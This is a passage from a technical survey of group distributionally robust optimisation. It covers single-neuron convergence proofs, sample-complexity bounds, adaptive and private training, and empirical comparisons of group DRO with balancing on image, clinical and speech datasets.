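The proof tracks a quantity that combines the neuron and the weights. Write J(w, λ) for the penalised objective F(w, λ) − νD(λ), and λ* for the worst weights for w*. The gap at step t is

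G_t = J(w_t, λ*) − J(w*, λ_t).

In a convex game this gap is never negative. Here it can be, but sharpness gives

G_t ≥ (c_1/2)‖w_t − w*‖² − (12β²B/c_1) OPT_m.

A small gap therefore forces the neuron close to w*, up to an error proportional to OPT_m.

### Bounding the gap from above

To show that the gap becomes small, the proof needs a lower bound on the risk of w*, using only quantities measured at the current neuron. For a convex loss the tangent provides one. Cao and colleagues prove a substitute that they call linearisation. Combined with sharpness, it gives for every group

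L_k(w*) ≥ L_k(w_t) + v_k(w_t)·(w* − w_t) + (3c_1/4)‖w* − w_t‖² − (24β²B/c_1) OPT_m,

where v_k is the group's average surrogate gradient. Apart from the last term, this is the inequality for a strongly convex loss, with the surrogate in place of the gradient.

The proof of linearisation separates the examples on which the neuron's prediction is too high from those on which it is too low. In both cases, the convexity of σ gives a bound containing a slope σ′. Replacing this slope with β introduces an error, but because σ never decreases, the harmful part of that error depends only on σ(w*·x) − y, the mistakes of the best neuron, and would be zero if w* made none.

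Adding up these inequalities over the run, with weights a_t, cancels most of the terms between one step and the next. The upper and lower bounds on the total gap together give

‖w_n − w*‖² ≤ 4D_0/(1 + c_1A_n/2) + (320β²B/c_1²) OPT_m,

with OPT_m measured on the training sample. D_0 is half the squared distance from the start to w*, plus a small term for the weights. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second does not, however long the algorithm runs.

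Sharpness holds only for neurons of length at most 3‖w*‖, and nobody knows ‖w*‖ in advance. The proof therefore uses induction to show that every neuron stays within this limit. The starting point w = 0 satisfies it, and if all the neurons so far have done so, the bounds above ensure that the next one does too.

### Why negative weights break the usual argument

The algorithm must update the neuron before it computes the new weights λ_t, but the bound on the gap depends on λ_t. The algorithm therefore uses the extrapolated weights λ̄ as a prediction of λ_t. Some entries of λ̄ can be negative, which complicates the standard proof.

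The standard proof multiplies each group's lower bound by the group's weight and adds the results. A negative weight reverses the inequality. For example, if a group's risk is 3 and the tangent gives a lower bound of 2, a weight of −0.05 makes the weighted risk −0.15, which is below the weighted bound of −0.10. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by requiring nonnegative weights on every nonlinear loss.

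Cao and colleagues reorder the argument. They first linearise with the true weights λ_t, which are never negative, and then replace λ_t with λ̄ in the resulting expression. Because that expression is linear in the weights, the sign of a weight no longer matters, and the replacement adds an error proportional to λ_t − λ̄.

That error splits into a part from the latest change in the weights and a part from the change before it. The extrapolation uses the factor a_{t−1}/a_t so that most of the second part cancels the error left over from the previous step. The remainder is small if neither the neuron nor the weights moved far, and the penalties for moving in parts 3 and 4 of the algorithm offset it. Since the factor is at most 1, the absolute values of the extrapolated weights add up to at most 3, which limits the other error terms.

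### The 2024 predecessor

Li and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for a single neuron, but with an adversary that reweights individual examples instead of groups. Their work and that of Cao and colleagues differ in several other ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary reweights | single examples | K groups |
| Penalty | chi-squared, with a large ν | KL or chi-squared, ν may be zero |
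| Extrapolated quantity | the neuron's weighted gradient | the group weights |
| Margin condition | only in the direction of w* | in every direction, in every group |

Reweighting groups makes the proof easier. Whatever the group weights are, the weighted risk of w* is at most OPT_m. An adversary who reweights single examples can instead pick out the people for whom w* does worst, and their average loss may be far above its benchmark. Li and colleagues control this with the chi-squared divergence between the current and the final weights. The penalty must be strong enough to absorb the resulting error, so ν has to be at least

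8β²√(6B) × √(OPT_(2) + ε)/c_1,

where OPT_(2) is the mean squared loss of w*, that is, the mean fourth power of its errors.

In practice, this means the adversary can barely change the weights. If we set α, β, γ, ζ and B to 1, then ν must be at least 15,000 for ε = 0.01, even if w* makes no mistakes. The theorem's bound on the divergence then implies that the worst-case weights differ from equal weights by at most 0.03% in root-mean-square terms. A guarantee against such small shifts is little more than a guarantee for the average loss. The result of Cao and colleagues is therefore a real advance, because it removes the lower limit on ν and so covers the unpenalised worst-group objective.

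The price is the stronger margin condition. Because Li and colleagues require it only at w*, their neuron can have an intercept.

### From the worst mixture to every group

Cao and colleagues state their bound on the loss for the mixture of groups with weights λ*. A group with zero weight in λ* does not count in this mixture, so the bound alone does not rule out the trained neuron doing very badly on that group, which is what worst-group training is meant to prevent.

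The bound on the distance closes this hole. In any group k,

L_k(w_n) ≤ 2L_k(w*) + 2E[(σ(w_n·x) − σ(w*·x))²] ≤ 2 OPT_m + 10β²B‖w_n − w*‖².

The first step uses (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The second uses the limit β on the slope and the tail condition, under which the mean of (u·x)² is at most 5B. Inserting the distance bound gives, for the worst-group risk,

Φ(w_n) ≤ (2 + 20Bβ²C_3²) OPT_m + 20Bβ²C_3² ε.

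This has the same constants as the published bound for the mixture, so the guarantee extends to every group at no extra cost.

### How large is the constant?

The published formulas determine the factor in front of OPT_m. The table gives this factor for two cases, using natural logarithms. In the first, α, β, γ, ζ and B are all 1. The second is a ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs, for which γ = 0.6, ζ = 0.274 and B = 0.872 are close to the most favourable choice.

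| Quantity | Formula | All constants 1 | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_0 | γζα/[6B ln(20B/ζ²)] | 0.056 | 0.0058 |
| c_1 | c_0²/(24B) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C_3 | 31β√B/c_1 | 2.4 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Factor on OPT_m | 2 + 20Bβ²C_3² | 1.2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

The first case cannot occur, because no distribution meets both the margin condition and the tail condition with these constants. Applied to a direction and its opposite, the margin condition requires inputs of size at least 1 to contribute at least 2 to the mean square, but the tail condition allows them to contribute at most 5/e, or about 1.84.

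Cao and colleagues say that they did not try to reduce the constants and expect that others can. With the current constants, the guarantee is very weak for ordinary data. In the example where the groups need w = 1 and w = 2, a neuron that outputs 0 for everyone has a worst-group risk of 2, which is 16 times the best possible but still well within the guarantee. The proof uses this zero neuron as a fallback when OPT_m is too large relative to ‖w*‖². In that case, the learner compares it with the trained neuron and keeps the one with the lower risk.

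The step counts also omit large constants. In the first case, the prescribed step size starts at no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and grows by at most about one part in 10¹² per step. If ‖w*‖ = 1, the first term of the distance bound takes at least 3 trillion steps to fall to 0.1. A practitioner would use much larger steps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The theorem is most informative when one neuron fits every group perfectly (OPT_m = 0). The algorithm then gets as close to w* as desired, a guarantee that does not follow from stationarity.

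### Average-loss training meets nearly the same bound

When OPT_m is small, a single neuron fits every group well, so worst-group training has little left to correct. Under the same assumptions, average-loss training satisfies almost the same guarantee.

Let w_avg be the neuron with the lowest average loss over the whole population, whatever the sizes of the groups. Its average loss is no higher than that of w*, which is at most OPT_m. Both neurons' predictions are therefore close to the labels on average, so they must be close to each other, with a mean squared difference of at most 4 OPT_m. By sharpness,

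‖w_avg − w*‖² ≤ 4 OPT_m/c_1.

Finding w_avg exactly may be too hard. But the theorem also applies with K = 1, when the whole population is a single group and there are no weights to adjust. This version comes within C_3(√OPT_m + √ε) of w_avg. Its distance from w* is then at most

(C_3 + 2/√c_1)√OPT_m + C_3√ε.

With all the constants set to 1, C_3 is about 240,000 and 2/√c_1 is 176, so ignoring the groups weakens the guarantee by less than 0.1%. The difference is this small because, under the margin condition, every group's inputs vary in all directions, so the majority's data are enough to find a neuron that fits every group.

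A simpler bound is useful when there are few groups, and it holds for any type of model and any nonnegative loss. If a model exactly minimises the equally weighted average of the risks of K groups, its worst-group risk is at most K times the lowest achievable. This is because its worst-group risk can't exceed the sum of its group risks. That sum is no larger than the sum for the model with the lowest worst-group risk, which is at most K times that model's worst-group risk.

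The theorem therefore shows that training with extrapolated group weights can work despite a nonconvex loss, but not that the weights help the worst-off group. Showing that would require a guarantee with a much smaller factor. In the example with w = 1 and w = 2, suppose 90% of people belong to group 1. Average-loss training then gives w = 1.1 and a worst-group risk of 0.405, about 3.2 times the best. Only a factor below about 3.2 would prove that worst-group training does better in this example.

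### Networks that fit every training example

A very large network can fit every training example perfectly. Such a network, called an interpolating network, has zero training loss in every group. No model can have a lower worst-group risk on the training data, so the network is a global solution of the min-max objective on those data, even if the loss is nonconvex.

But the group weights then have no effect, because each multiplies a loss of zero. Every choice of λ gives the same solution, including the equal weights used at the start of training. With cross-entropy the loss only approaches zero, but *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* notes that the weights still stop affecting such classifiers if training continues for long enough.

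That paper proposes Bi-level GDRO, which gives the adversary and the model separate objectives, and describes the method as provably convergent. The model trains on a cross-entropy-like loss with an adjustable temperature. This loss can provably trade performance between demographic groups even when the classifier interpolates. Because an interpolating classifier already fits every group's training examples, the trade must be in performance on people outside the training data.

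## How many samples are needed from each group?

A network can fit every training example and still do badly on new people from one group. A learner can only estimate each group risk L_k(θ) from examples. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring the worst-group risk within ε of the best possible. It differs from oracle complexity because an algorithm can compute many gradients from one example. For instance, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, Carmon and Hausler (2022) measure oracle complexity by counting loss and gradient evaluations on a fixed training set.

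Researchers use two sampling models. In on-demand sampling, the learner chooses a group at each step and receives a fresh, independent example from it. A company that buys new photographs of whichever group its software handles worst approximates this model. A fixed dataset already contains n_k examples from each group k, and the groups usually differ in size. Most of the theorems assume on-demand sampling, although demographic data usually come as fixed datasets.

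### The smallest group sets the error

If a single model is chosen before anyone looks at the data, and the loss counts its mistakes, then its error rate measured on n examples from a group has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), so two standard errors are at most 1/√n. With 56 examples this is about 0.13, and a measured error rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between 27% and 53%. Reducing 0.13 to 0.05 takes 400 examples from that group, and adding examples from other groups does not help, however many there are.

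Training makes the problem worse, because the learner picks a model that does well on the examples, and some models do well by luck. For a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, the gap between measured and true error can be about √(d/n), so keeping it to ε takes about d/ε² examples from each group. If d is 56 or more, the class may be able to fit any labels on the 56 examples, and zero training error is then no evidence that the model works for that group. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) find in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* that, in min-max training, the size of the smallest group's dataset governs the gap between training and test risk.

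### What each guarantee costs

The table gives the total number of draws across all groups, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The examples use K = 10, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, so 1/ε² = 400.

| Setting | Draws | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, bounded slope | K log K/ε² | 9,200 | convexity |
| Classifiers, randomised predictor | (d + K)/ε² | 404,000 | near-exact fitting |
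| Classifiers, one model from the class | dK/ε² | 4,000,000 | a search over the whole class |
| Classifiers, one of which is never wrong | (d + K)/ε | 20,200 | a perfect model exists |
| Single neuron, length at most W | KW⁴d/ε² | 4,000,000 for W = 1 | conditions on inputs and activation |

For classifiers, d is the VC dimension. For the neuron, it is the number of inputs.

The simplest way to choose one classifier is to draw 400,000 examples from each group and pick the classifier with the lowest measured worst-group error. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that any algorithm that must output one model from the class needs a total of dK/ε² examples, up to constants. Their own algorithm outputs a randomised predictor and needs only (d + K)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower bound. Peng (2023) reached nearly the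 same rate at about the same time in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, but with an exponential-time algorithm.

These rates show how the required number of samples grows, but they should not be read as actual sample counts. With its published constants, the algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues would draw about 270 trillion examples in its first round for the case in the table. Their lower bound, in contrast, has a very small constant. The theorem covers only ε below 0.01, and at ε = 0.005 it proves that some problem requires 1,667 draws, where dK/ε² is 400 million.

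### Why adaptive sampling saves data

The algorithm has the same structure as MinimaxFair. Refitting the model in each round requires estimating the weighted risk F accurately, which takes less data than estimating each group's risk accurately.

Suppose the ten groups have equal weights and the learner has 404,000 examples, 40,400 from each. Within one group, the measured error can be off by about √(1,000/40,400) = 0.16. These deviations are independent across groups, so they partly cancel in the weighted average, which is accurate to about 0.05. In general, a group with weight λ_k needs only a fraction λ_k of the 404,000 examples.

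As the weights change, the learner draws more examples from any group whose weight reaches a new high, and reuses all earlier examples. The total is therefore about 404,000 times the sum of the groups' highest weights. If two groups peak at 0.5 and 0.4 and the other eight at 0.15, the sum is 2.1. In the worst case, every group would hold nearly all the weight at some point, which would bring the sum close to 10 and cancel the saving.

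Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when K is large. It takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds for a group's weight to grow from 1/8 to 1/4, and the whole run lasts only about (log K)/ε² rounds. At most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 at the same time, so the number of groups that ever reach 1/4 grows only logarithmically with K. A finer version of this argument covers the smaller weights.

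Reusing samples matters as much as choosing the right group. An earlier algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues drew new samples for every fit and needed d/ε⁴ + K/ε² of them, or about 160 million in the example. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues use fresh samples only to measure each new model's losses, which accounts for the K/ε² term in their bound.

### Why insisting on one model costs more

The drawback of this saving, by the same calculation, is that a model fitted to 40,400 examples per group may have a risk in any one group that is 0.16 higher than it appears, even though its weighted risk is estimated accurately. When the fresh measurements reveal this, the group's weight rises and later models do better on it. Each group's risk is accurate when averaged over all rounds, so the randomised predictor is good for every group, although any single model in the run may not be.

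To guarantee a model's performance, we need to know its risk in every group to within ε. Because the learner may choose any model in the class, each group needs its own d/ε² examples.

The lower bound applies only to models from the class. A deterministic predictor built from several models might need less data, though such predictors can be very hard to compute. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether, with unlimited computing time, such a predictor can be built from few samples using the class only through a fitting routine. If the label distribution for each input is the same in every group, the conversion described earlier adds only about 4,000 examples in the table's case, ignoring logarithms, compared with 3.6 million for a model from the class.

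### Convex losses and the single neuron

For convex losses, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, draw one example from every group at each step, then update both θ and λ. After T steps, the expected worst-group risk of the average model exceeds the best by at most

2√(10(D²G² + ln K)/T),

where D measures the size of the parameter set and G bounds the slope of the loss. With DG = 1, ten groups and ε = 0.05, this guarantees success after about 528,000 draws. The bound for the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues is K times as large, so that algorithm would need about 5.3 million draws.

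The second algorithm draws a single example per step, from group k with probability λ_k. It treats the groups as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it. The number of draws grows like (D²G² + K ln K)/ε², so K no longer multiplies D²G². For DG = 10, the published bounds give 16.4 million draws for the first algorithm and 1.9 million for the second.

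Cao and colleagues' rate of Kd/ε² samples for a single neuron is higher than the optimal rate for convex group DRO, although they state that the two match. The convex bounds contain the slope G and not the number of inputs d, so the comparison depends on how G grows with d. For a neuron with squared loss, the slope is proportional to the length of the input vector, which is about √d for standard Gaussian inputs, so G² grows like d. The first convex algorithm then needs about Kd/ε² samples, as the neuron does. But the optimal convex rate is (D²G² + K)/ε² (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024, *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*), which becomes (d + K)/ε². With 10 groups and 1,000 inputs, the neuron's rate is about ten times higher. If G stays constant instead, the convex optimum is K/ε² and the neuron's rate is higher by a factor of d.

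The full theorem also multiplies the sample size by W⁴, so allowing a neuron of length 2 instead of 1 raises the number of samples in the example from 4 million to 64 million. Even with that many samples, the theorem gives only the constant-factor guarantee described earlier.

### Drawing from the group that is currently worst off

Abernethy and colleagues replace the group weights with a simpler rule. At each step, they measure every group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draw one fresh example from the group with the highest loss and take a gradient step on it. For convex losses, the average model's optimisation error after T steps shrinks like 1/√T. The comparison sets add an error that does not shrink with T and whose size is determined by the smallest set. If the learner reuses stored examples instead of drawing fresh ones, the guarantee covers only the training data.

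They tested the rule with logistic regression on 1,885 survey records, predicting cannabis use for respondents from the US, the UK and elsewhere. UK respondents, the worst-off group, ended with a loss of 0.589, the same as under MinimaxFair. MinimaxFair examined data points about 10 million times before it converged, and the rule needed far fewer examinations. It was fastest with a comparison set of 20 people per group. Such a small set gives noisy loss estimates, but the UK group's final loss was 0.11 above the next highest, so the worst-off group was probably easy to identify. These results are on the training data, so they show that the rule needs less computation, but not whether it needs fewer samples.

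A larger experiment, predicting hospital readmission from 101,766 diabetes records, did use separate test data. A third of the records were used for training, and patients were divided into five age groups. The worst-off group, patients in their seventies, had an error rate of 36.2% on the training data and 36.5% on the test data. Sampling error was small with a linear model and thousands of examples per group on average. Abernethy and colleagues also trained a small neural network with the same rule, but without averaging or a guarantee. Its test loss for the worst-off group was lower than with ordinary training.

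Training can draw nearly all its samples from a group that is hard for any model to predict. In an example from Zhang, Bai and colleagues, one group's outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 15 other groups' outcomes are mostly 1. The min-max prediction is 0.5, which gives every group a squared loss of 0.25. Minimising the average risk of the five worst-off groups gives a prediction of 0.8, which lowers the average loss of the 15 groups to 0.08 and raises the first group's loss to 0.34. The researchers describe this as reducing the influence of an outlier. If the groups are demographic, however, the outlier may be the group that the objective was meant to protect.

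### Unequal budgets

Suppose that a fixed dataset has 5,600 examples from one group and 56 from another. The simplest method draws one example from each group per step and stops after 56 steps. Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose two ways to use the remaining 5,544. One includes the small group in only 1% of the steps. The other takes few steps, with 100 examples from the large group for each one from the small group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on the error are:

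| Method | Group with 5,600 | Group with 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal draws, then stop | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Small group in 1% of steps | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| Larger batches for the large group | 0.031 | 0.15 |

The extra data improve only the large group's bound. The first alternative guarantees nothing for the small group, because the loss is never above 1.

Both alternatives also change the objective to minimising the maximum of p_kL_k(θ), where the scale factor p_k is larger for groups with more data. In this example, the large group's factor is 100 times the small group's in the first alternative and 4.8 times in the second. Even under the second, a model could leave the small group with 4.8 times the large group's risk and still count as balanced. This does little harm if some model has almost no risk in any group. Otherwise, the method favours the majority for having more data, which is the problem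 worst-group training was supposed to solve.

### When few groups compete for worst

If some groups are never close to being the worst off, drawing from them is a waste. Nguyen and colleagues assume that, for every model, there is a set of at most s groups whose risks are all at least a margin g above those of the other groups. Their algorithm first draws a comparison set from every group. At each step it then uses these sets to find the groups that might be worst and draws only from them. For convex losses and a model with n parameters, the number of draws is about

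Kn/g² + (D²G² + s)/ε²,

so s replaces K in the term that grows as ε shrinks.

The first term can outweigh the saving. With K = 10, s = 2, n = 1,000, g = 0.2 and DG = 1, the comparison sets take 250,000 draws. At ε = 0.05, the standard rate (D²G² + K)/ε² is only 4,400, so the new method needs far more samples. At ε = 0.001, the standard rate is 11 million and the new one is 3.25 million. The two are equal near ε = 0.006. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version whose leading terms do not depend on n when ε is much smaller than the margin. In their experiments, the condition held around the best model, but the theorem requires it to hold for every model.

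### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in the data. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient, shortening any gradient longer than a set maximum, and adds random noise to the sum. Clipping conflicts with group weights because multiplying a small group's gradients by a large weight makes them longer, and clipping then shortens them again.

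Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, give a group more influence by drawing more examples from it instead. Each member of a small group then takes part in more steps and would lose more privacy, so their algorithm, ASC, clips that group's gradients more tightly. The table gives worst-group test accuracy at the same level of privacy.

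| Method | Digits, with few 8s | Celebrity photographs | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DP-SGD with weighted losses | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| Earlier private method, adapted | 7.5% | 34.0% | 35.7% |
| ASC | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

ASC also had the highest average accuracy over groups on all three datasets. On bank fraud, though, its lead over weighted losses was within the variation between runs, and random guessing would have given every group 50% accuracy.

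Privacy also limits how much a group can contribute to training, whatever its weight. In a long run, the gradient length permitted for each example is inversely proportional to the share of the group drawn at each step. Doubling the draws from a group halves the length permitted for each, so the group's maximum contribution depends only on its size. A group of 56 could contribute at most 1% as much as a group of 5,600. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues did not reach this limit in their experiments, where the smallest group of digits had 474 examples. Their definition of privacy protects a person's features and label but not their group membership, which may be the most sensitive part of demographic data.

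### What survives for a neural network

The guarantees of Abernethy, Nguyen, Zhang, Bai and their colleagues all require convex losses. The convergence theorem for private training does too, and it also leaves out clipping. The (d + K)/ε² result holds without convexity, but it requires a routine that fits each weighted problem to within ε/100 of the minimum, and nobody has one for neural networks.

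The bound of d/ε² examples per group holds without either condition. It ensures that measured and true error rates are close for every classifier in the class, including whichever one training finds. But d is the VC dimension, which for a neural network can exceed the number of parameters. With d at one million and ε at 0.05, the formula gives 400 million examples from each group.

Testing on people whose data played no part in training is much cheaper, because d drops out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, n test examples per group are enough to measure all K error rates to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

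n ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

For ten groups, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 1,200 people per group. The number rises to about 2,100 if a team uses the same data to choose among 100 saved versions of the network, much as Sagawa and colleagues chose a training epoch by its worst-group accuracy. With 56 people per group and a single network, the margin ε is 0.23.

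## Do the worst-off groups end up better off?

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on neural networks in three tasks, each with a misleading clue in the training data. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs described earlier, gender is a clue to hair colour. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction. Each group combines a correct answer with one value of the clue, so blond men are one group in CelebA. Only the CelebA groups involve a demographic attribute.

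The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set and length of training | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO | Overall, average-loss training | Overall, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, full | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Waterbirds, full | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
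| MultiNLI, full | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

After full training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. By then the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. As explained earlier, a network with zero training loss in every group is optimal under both objectives. If the largest group loss is 0.001, neither objective can fall by more than 0.001. On CelebA, the worst group's good training results did not carry over to new images, and the training losses do not measure that failure, however they are weighted.

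Waterbirds is an exception. Many different networks fit its training data perfectly, and group weights can influence which one training reaches because they affect training while the losses are still above zero. This may explain the gain, but the objective does not guarantee it.

Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data, before the network can fit every group. Training then has to trade one group's errors against another's, so the choice of objective matters. On CelebA, early-stopped average-loss training classified 14.2% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 85.1% for group DRO. This time the difference carried over to the test images.

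The early-stopped rows overstate group DRO's advantage, because stopping early made average-loss training worse on both image tasks. Compared with the best version of average-loss training that Sagawa and colleagues report, group DRO still raises worst-group accuracy by 47 points on CelebA, 26 on Waterbirds and 12 on MultiNLI, while overall accuracy falls by about 3, 4 and 1 points respectively. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters, at least 1,000 times the usual one, worked almost as well as early stopping on the image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

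Even with such a penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group, which has 56 training images, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_k to the training loss of group k, where n_k is the group's size and C is a constant the user tunes. With C = 1, this adds 0.134 for a group of 56 and 0.013 for a group of 5,600, so training prioritises the smaller group, whose test loss is likely to be higher.

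### Balancing the groups instead

Group DRO gives small groups more influence than their size would, and it adjusts that influence during training. A simpler method, balancing, keeps the groups' influence equal and fixed, either by giving each of the K groups a weight of 1/K or by sampling equally from each. If balancing helps the worst-off group just as much, the min-max game is unnecessary.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied a form of balancing that takes little compute. The method trains a network in the ordinary way, discards its last layer and trains a new one on data held out from the first stage. In the version called deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out data contain equal numbers from every group. Retraining brought a large improvement when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data,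 and none when they had the same imbalance. The experiments did not support what the researchers had first suspected, that the benefit came from the geometry of the network's internal features.

Retraining only the last layer also avoids the main difficulty, nonconvexity. With cross-entropy, the loss is convex in the last layer's parameters, so the convex guarantees apply to that layer. But the other layers keep the weights they learned from average-loss training. If they have not learned the features that a small group needs, retraining the last layer cannot add those features.

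Recent comparisons differ on whether DFR or group DRO is better. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collected worst-group accuracies from earlier papers. DFR scored higher on Waterbirds (92.1% against 90.7%), and group DRO scored higher on CelebA (89.3% against 86.9%). These figures come from different laboratories, so gaps of one or two points mean little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected a biased network more than DFR did, though it took longer to train. On one artificial data set, group DRO raised minority-group accuracy from almost zero to about half, while majority-group accuracy fell.

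Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion five years earlier in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using networks trained in full. Balancing the data matched the best specialised methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing among finished models and much less during training.

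On these benchmarks, most of the improvement over average-loss training seems to come from giving small groups equal influence. The benchmarks also suit both methods, because each benchmark has a strong shortcut that works for most examples but fails for a known group. A network can stop using that shortcut without doing much worse on any group. Gains may be harder to get when groups are defined only by race, sex or age.

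### Patients

Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the chambers of the heart in magnetic resonance images. They deliberately made the training set unequal, with 4,221 White and 15 Black volunteers. The table gives the median Dice score, which measures how much the network's outline overlaps an expert's and is 1 for a perfect match.

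| Method | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Reweighing (fixed weights) | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |

Oversampling, which fills half of every batch with Black subjects, almost closed the gap, while group DRO closed less than half of it. The comparison is not quite fair, because Lee and colleagues had to train group DRO with a different loss function. The usual loss includes the Dice score of a whole batch, which can't be split into losses for individual images.

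Reweighing should match oversampling on average, since both give the two groups equal total influence. Lee and colleagues suggest that reweighing did badly because it reduced the influence of White subjects, but oversampling reduces it just as much. The noise described earlier for rare groups is a more likely reason. Each Black subject counted 281 times as much as a White one, so batches without a Black subject had almost no effect and the few with one had a very large effect.

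The gain from oversampling did not carry over to a test on 84 patients at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where the score for Black patients was 0.879 with average-loss training and 0.872 with oversampling. Lee and colleagues did not test group DRO there. Cropping the images around the heart raised the score to 0.903, and combining cropping with oversampling raised it to 0.920. Earlier work had traced much of the bias to differences in parts of the image outside the heart, which cropping can remove but group weights cannot.

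In the lung-disease experiment, Johnny and colleagues report a large gain for women with squamous cell carcinoma. Group DRO reached an F1 score of 0.636 for them, compared with 0.462 for focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. But 0.636 is the highest score from five runs that, as explained earlier, probably differ only by chance. The lowest score for these women was 0.316, and the average was 0.437, slightly below focal loss.

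The broadest clinical test is an older one, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It compared methods on five prediction tasks, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, and its largest database covered 212,140 patients. The researchers grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age. They tried five variants of group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group, and choosing the model with the best worst-group score.

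With few exceptions, no method beat average-loss training for the worst-off group or any other. When predicting deaths, for instance, the model ranked male patients by risk less accurately than female patients, and no variant of group DRO corrected this. The exceptions mostly concerned calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. Balanced sampling cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group may require more data from that group, or measurements that better predict its outcomes.

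*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* found small gains from group DRO. The study used the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival. The C-index rose from 0.676 to 0.688 for patients recorded as "Other", but Asian patients had the lowest score, 0.667, and it stayed about the same or improved only slightly. A second fairness method gave nearly the same results as group DRO.

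*Beyond Demographic Balance*, an October 2026 study of hospital deaths, found that judgements of the same intervention can differ depending on whether they use accuracy, sensitivity or the false positive rate. It also warns that results for one attribute at a time can hide differences among combinations of attributes. Methods that equalise error rates can also leave every group worse off. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* studied patients treated for opioid addiction and found that setting a separate decision threshold for each group often narrowed the gaps by raising both error rates for every group compared.

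### Languages

The clearest case of group DRO harming the group it should protect comes from speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained two large speech models on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. When a model performs badly in a language, its errors affect the people who speak it, although languages are not demographic groups in the usual sense. They compared methods in 14 settings by the share of characters the model got wrong.

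Group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in seven of the 14 settings, and raised the average over languages in all of them. In one setting, the error rate of the worst language, Cantonese, rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.) Group DRO helped in some other settings. In one, the error rate for Japanese fell from 90.0% to 62.2%.

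The losses for different languages were not comparable. The standard loss for this task tends to grow with the length of a recording, and the Spanish recordings were long. Spanish therefore received a large weight, even though the models performed better on it than on most other languages. Dividing the loss by the length did not solve the problem.

Bartelds and colleagues computed each group's loss on batches with the same total duration and replaced the loss L_k in the exponential update with L_k/(λ_k + α), where α is a positive constant. A group whose weight λ_k is already large then gains weight more slowly. With both changes, the worst language did better than under average-loss training in all 14 settings. The error rate for Cantonese fell to 48.1% in the setting above.

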